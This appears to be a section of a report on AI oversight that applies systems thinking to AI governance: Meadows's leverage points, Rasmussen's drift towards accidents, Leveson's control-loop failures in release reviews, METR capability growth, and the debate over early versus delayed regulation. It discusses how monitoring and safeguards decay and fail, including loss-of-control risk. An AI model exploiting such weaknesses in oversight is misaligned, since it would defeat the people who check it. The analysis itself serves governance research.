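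A single rule is more likely to last if someone other than the people who adopted it can enforce it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks, and legislators made it binding only later. Legislators have not made OpenAI's rule about alerts binding, and the managers who introduced it can still withdraw it.

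## The systems-thinking case for changing structures

If managers can withdraw a safety rule when it becomes expensive, hiring more careful managers may not help for long, because they will face the same competitors and investors. Systems thinkers argue more generally that people's behaviour depends heavily on the rules, information and incentives around them, so changing those should have a larger and more lasting effect than replacing the people or intervening once.

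The argument comes mainly from three writers. Donella Meadows was an environmental scientist who built computer models of economies and natural resources. Jens Rasmussen studied industrial accidents in Denmark, and Nancy Leveson is an American engineer who specialises in the safety of software-controlled machines.

### Meadows's twelve leverage points

In a 1999 essay, *Leverage Points*, Meadows ranked twelve ways to change a system, from the weakest (number 12) to the strongest (number 1). She was not writing about AI, but most of her list has a fairly clear equivalent in AI oversight:

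| Rank | Leverage point | Equivalent in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers (parameters) | The value of a compute threshold, or the size of a fine |
| 11 | Buffers | Spare time before a launch for repairs and repeat tests |
| 10 | Physical layout | Whether test environments connect to the internet |
| 9 | Delays | How long a review takes, or how often a regulator updates a threshold |
| 8 | Feedback that corrects a problem | Monitoring that leads to a pause |
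| 7 | Feedback that feeds on itself | AI that speeds up the development of more AI |
| 6 | Information flows | Incident reports and published audits |
| 5 | Rules | Stop authority, or a ban on choosing one's own auditor |
| 4 | The power to change the structure | Who can rewrite a safety framework |
| 3 | Goals | A duty to put a company's mission before profit |
| 2 | The beliefs behind the system | Whether people expect developers to prove a model safe before release |
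| 1 | The ability to step outside any set of beliefs | No obvious equivalent |

If the EU raised its compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, fewer models would face the duties for systemic risk, but the duties, the reviewers and their powers would stay the same. That is why Meadows put parameters last in her ranking of leverage points. Disclosure ranks higher because it lets people react to facts they didn't have before, and stop authority ranks higher still because it changes what a developer may do. A single clause can contain changes at two levels, because the decision to have a threshold is a rule and the threshold's value is a parameter.

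Companies' safety frameworks are weakest at number 4, since management can usually rewrite them.

Meadows's best example of an information flow is a 1986 US law that made factories report their toxic emissions publicly but set no new limits on them. She wrote that emissions had fallen by 40% by 1990. The factories estimated their own emissions and there was no comparison group, so the law's real effect may have been smaller. Disclosure is also less effective when the company controls it, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report on its research.

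### How organisations drift towards danger

A good structure can also decay. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured an organisation moving around inside three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third.

Managers push the organisation away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overwork by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures move it towards the third boundary. People notice costs and workload every day, but they may get no sign that they are close to an accident.

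Backup safeguards can make this worse, because a lapse in one of them has no visible effect while the others still work. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 1% of attacks, so one attack in a million gets past all three. If one team lets its safeguard slip until it misses 10%, one attack in 100,000 gets through, which the team will probably never notice. If all three teams do the same, one in 1,000 gets through, a thousand times as many as before, even though no team did anything that seemed reckless.

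Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, its cargo, its passenger numbers and its timetable had each tried to save money or time, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that preventing the final mistake before an accident like this would probably only postpone the accident.

Oversight bodies can drift too. According to Rasmussen, competition in the weak shipping market of the 1980s stopped insurers and national authorities from acting as checks on safety, and shipowners gained influence over the classification societies, the private organisations that inspect and certify ships. AI developers that choose their own auditors could gain similar influence over them.

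Rasmussen was sceptical of two common remedies. If engineers add a safety margin, people tend to use it up, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. Campaigns for a better safety culture work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. An AI developer could help staff see the boundary by tracking how many monitoring alerts they close without investigating, or how often a team shortens its tests to meet a launch date.

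The theory is plausible but hard to test. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but not that real organisations drift for these reasons, because the modellers built in the pressures Rasmussen described.

Recent events at AI companies only partly fit the theory. Anthropic's decision to drop its general commitment to pause looks like drift under competition, while OpenAI's stricter monitoring after the Hugging Face incident looks like the opposite. Rasmussen could call the second case a temporary counterpressure, but a theory that explains both tightening and loosening needs a sharper prediction, such as that safeguards weaken during long periods without an incident. Researchers could check this if developers kept records of their testing time and the exceptions they granted.

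### Oversight as a control loop

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a committee or a computer, acts on a process, gets information about the result, and adjusts. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out four conditions for this to work:

1. **Goal.** The controller knows which limits it has to enforce.
2. **Action.** It can change what the process does.
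3. **Observation.** It can find out what state the process is in.
4. **Model.** It understands the process well enough to predict what its actions will do.

Suppose a developer's safety committee reviews a new model that is good at hacking. The committee's goal is to prevent a release for as long as ordinary users could get working attacks out of the model. It can hold the release, it receives test results, and it has some idea of how the safeguards might fail. Leveson's theory identifies four ways for its control to fail:

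| Failure | What happens in the review | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing action | Testers break the safeguards, but the committee does not hold the release | It did not see the result or did not grasp its importance |
| Wrong action | The committee orders a filter for the chatbot, but attackers use the model through other software | It misunderstood how people would use the model |
| Mistimed action | The committee orders a hold after outside partners already have the model | The test results reached it too late |
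| Action ended too soon | The committee lifts the hold when engineers report a repair, before anyone tests it | It treated the report as proof |

The last type of failure also includes action that goes on too long. If a committee keeps holding the release after testers have confirmed the repair, that is also a failure of control, even though nobody gets hurt. This makes Leveson's model more balanced than a call for more vetoes.

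The condition that the controller must understand the process is easy to overlook, because legislators can grant powers and access by law but not understanding. When OpenAI's responders let a suspicious evaluation continue in June, more access or authority would not have been enough to correct their judgement.

Leveson also warns against blaming whoever made the last mistake. In March 2018 a self-driving car Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. As Dobbe recounts, accident investigators named the driver's behaviour as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its failure to deal with their complacency. A more attentive driver might have prevented that crash, but Uber would still have been relying on people to stay alert through hours when almost nothing happened. A committee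 that has read many reassuring test reports could become complacent in the same way.

### When oversight is slower than AI

Mistimed action is a particular danger in a field that changes quickly. METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. After *t* months, the time horizon has therefore grown by a factor of:

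2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

The time horizon of the best models grows by 21% during a one-month review and by 78% over three months. If a regulator updates a threshold once a year, the time horizon will grow about tenfold between updates.

The 21% figure describes how far the rest of the field moves in a month, not how much the model under review improves during testing. It is therefore roughly what a developer gives up if it waits a month and its rivals don't. Not every threshold becomes outdated at this rate. If a model that can work alone for 100 hours is dangerous today, it will probably still be dangerous next year, though many more developers may have one. The safeguards attached to the threshold are more likely to become outdated, because engineers designed them for weaker models.

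*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that safeguards and oversight should match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities "at all times". To meet this standard, a regulator that revises its requirements yearly would have to write them for models with ten times the current time horizon. If it revised them quarterly, it would only have to write them for models with a time horizon 78% longer than the current one.

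The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put yearly growth between about 8 and 13 times. The horizons themselves were much less certain.

It is less clear whether the trend applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon had also been growing much more slowly than the extrapolations. If abilities in real work doubled only once a year, they would grow by about 6% during a one-month review, and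 yearly updates would be far less of a problem. For risks such as cyberattacks, where software skills matter most, it is probably safer to plan around the faster estimate.

Law is usually the slowest part of the system. Rasmussen reported that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed safety rules. Six years would allow 20 doublings, a factor of about a million. Although that is not a sensible forecast, it suggests that detailed rules about particular models would be obsolete by the time they were ready. American legislators partly avoided this problem in workplace safety by giving employers a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards and leaving the details to each company. The public worried that such laws were too loose to enforce, much as critics now worry about safety frameworks that AI companies write themselves.

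Meadows ranked delays only ninth because she thought that they were usually hard to shorten and that slowing the system down was easier. The opposite may be true of AI. An agency could revise a threshold every month if legislators let it, while slowing the whole industry would require cooperation between rivals and probably between governments.

### What systems thinkers recommend for AI

Researchers have applied these ideas to AI for several years. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI poses new technical problems, but that its structural problem is one people have already faced in managing ecosystems, economies and public health.

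In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommend looking beyond the model to conditions such as the safety team's budget, competitive pressure, the quality of monitoring and whether people are rewarded for safety work. They argue that searching for a single root cause of a failure leaves out much of what produced it. They also recommend separating duties so that nobody can control or misuse a system alone. The American rules on pathogen research would not meet this standard, because they made the funding agency the gatekeeper for review.

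*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises the first International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, for concentrating on technical fixes. A model can work reliably and still be part of an unsafe system, for example if a hospital lets it make decisions that nobody checks. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because safety depends on how and where people use a system. If that is right, a release review cannot establish that a general-purpose model is safe, although it can still find reasons not to release one.

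Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts list the states a system must never enter, map who controls what and what feedback they get, and then look for actions that could lead to harm. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) found that the method could identify possible sources of harm in both the development and operation of AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses it with algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms that governments use. An oversight body could apply the same method to its own procedures and would probably find gaps, which someone would then have to close to prevent harm.

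Another recommendation is to act early. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compare AI to a pandemic, in which lockdowns work best when imposed before anyone has complete information. They argue that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the drawbacks of early action often only add up. Regulators might therefore tighten a safety standard based on interim test results rather than wait for the final ones.

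The faster harm grows, the less certain a regulator needs to be before acting. Suppose a regulator can act now, or wait six months to find out whether a suspected problem is real and act only if it is. Acting costs 5 units at either time. A real problem does 1 unit of damage if the regulator acts now. If the damage doubles every month, it reaches 64 units after six months, and acting now is better if the chance that the problem is real exceeds about 7%. If the damage instead grows by 1 unit a month, it reaches only 7 units, and acting now is better only if the chance exceeds about 45%.

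The argument is therefore strong for a model that could help an attack spread between computer networks, and weaker for a biased hiring tool whose harm grows with its number of customers. Kolt and colleagues accept that the argument's strength depends on how closely an AI system connects to other systems. But they may underestimate the downside of acting early, because a developer that has to stop while its rivals continue could also fall behind at a compounding rate.

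Kolt and colleagues also want rules that change as evidence comes in, and they prefer broad standards to detailed lists of what should trigger regulatory action. Broad standards are less likely to become outdated, but they give officials more discretion, which is what critics dislike about the White House's unpublished threshold for reviewing models.

### Weaknesses of the argument

Meadows called her ranking tentative and accepted that every item had exceptions. No one has validated the order by comparing changes at different levels in similar systems. Allowing exceptions also makes the ranking hard to disprove, since a supporter can dismiss any result that doesn't fit as an exception.

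The best experiments in older fields support the view that structure matters, but they don't test Meadows's ranking. The audit reform in Gujarat, for example, changed a fee (a parameter), added repeat checks (corrective feedback) and changed who assigned auditors (a rule), all at once. The gap between California's maximum fines and the EU's suggests that some parameters also matter a great deal. Meadows herself thought a parameter could become powerful if it moved far enough to set off changes higher on her list.

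Another objection follows from the theory's own premise that small changes in a complex system can have large and surprising effects. If that is true, reformers cannot be confident about what a new structure will do. Rasmussen observed that people often adapted to local safety improvements in ways that cancelled them out. A structure can even backfire, as official clearance of some American medical devices may have done by shielding manufacturers from lawsuits. Mistakes also have larger effects at high-leverage points, and Meadows credited her teacher Jay Forrester with observing that people often find the right leverage point and push it in the wrong direction.

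Structures also last, which is a disadvantage when they are wrong. A misguided emergency order may end within weeks, while a bad law can survive for decades because companies, lawyers and officials have organised their work around it. Dobbe adds that formal safety methods always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships". Whoever maps an AI system decides whose harm counts and who gets a say, and people who weren't involved may find it difficult to change those decisions later.

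Systems thinkers also disagree about whether formal structure should come first. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the view that safety culture is "the most important to fix", and Dobbe considers the lesson about culture the most crucial of Leveson's seven. Dobbe's example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Aviation has a strong reputation for safety, but under competitive pressure Boeing bypassed some checks on how new engines would affect the aircraft's automated controls. Two of the planes crashed. Rasmussen would reply that a good culture weakens under the same pressure. Both sides may be right, because structure and culture affect each other. Staff are more likely to report a problem if rules protect them, but those rules work only if managers take them seriously.

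### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) offers a possible rival to the structural argument. Winter and Bullock think AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, but that nobody can yet predict its abilities or risks. They therefore argue that governments should avoid strict regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. They reject an immediate licensing system in which developers would have to prove that a model is safe, partly because regulation tends to be hard to reverse.

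One of their examples is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, R1, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and the work of turning the base model into R1, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But it does show how quickly a fixed threshold in a statute can become outdated. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the law covers and update the definition regularly.

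Most of their proposals are structural. They want developers to report safety information to the government, independent auditors to check developers' safety plans, and the law to protect employees who report serious dangers. They also want well-funded government testing and much better pay for technical staff. In Meadows's terms, they would strengthen information flows and the power to change the rules, and leave the strictest rules until later. They would spend almost any amount of public money on this. Their proposal conflicts with the case for giving a regulator stop authority now, but hardly with the rest of the structural argument.

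They also answer the objection that a government with more power to regulate will use it badly. Most of their measures gather information or build expertise, which officials would find harder to abuse than a power to shut companies down. They leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of the risk of abuse, though they recognise that a sudden disaster might require such powers.

Winter and Bullock's sharpest disagreement is with Kolt and colleagues, over when governments should act. Both call for better information and adaptable rules, but Kolt and colleagues would sometimes intervene on incomplete evidence, while Winter and Bullock want governments to make binding decisions under as little uncertainty as possible. Waiting makes sense if a clear warning will come early enough for the government to respond. But if legislators needed a year after the warning to pass a law, time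 horizons would grow about tenfold in that time on METR's trend. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

As a partial solution, they suggest passing a rule now that takes effect only if a stated event occurs. This would remove the wait for legislation, but legislators would have to describe the event in advance, and Winter and Bullock doubt that governments are good at predicting technology. An agency could update the description as it learned more. Legislators could also make the rule expire after a few years unless they renewed it, so that a mistake would not become permanent. However, a divided legislature might fail to renew a good rule.
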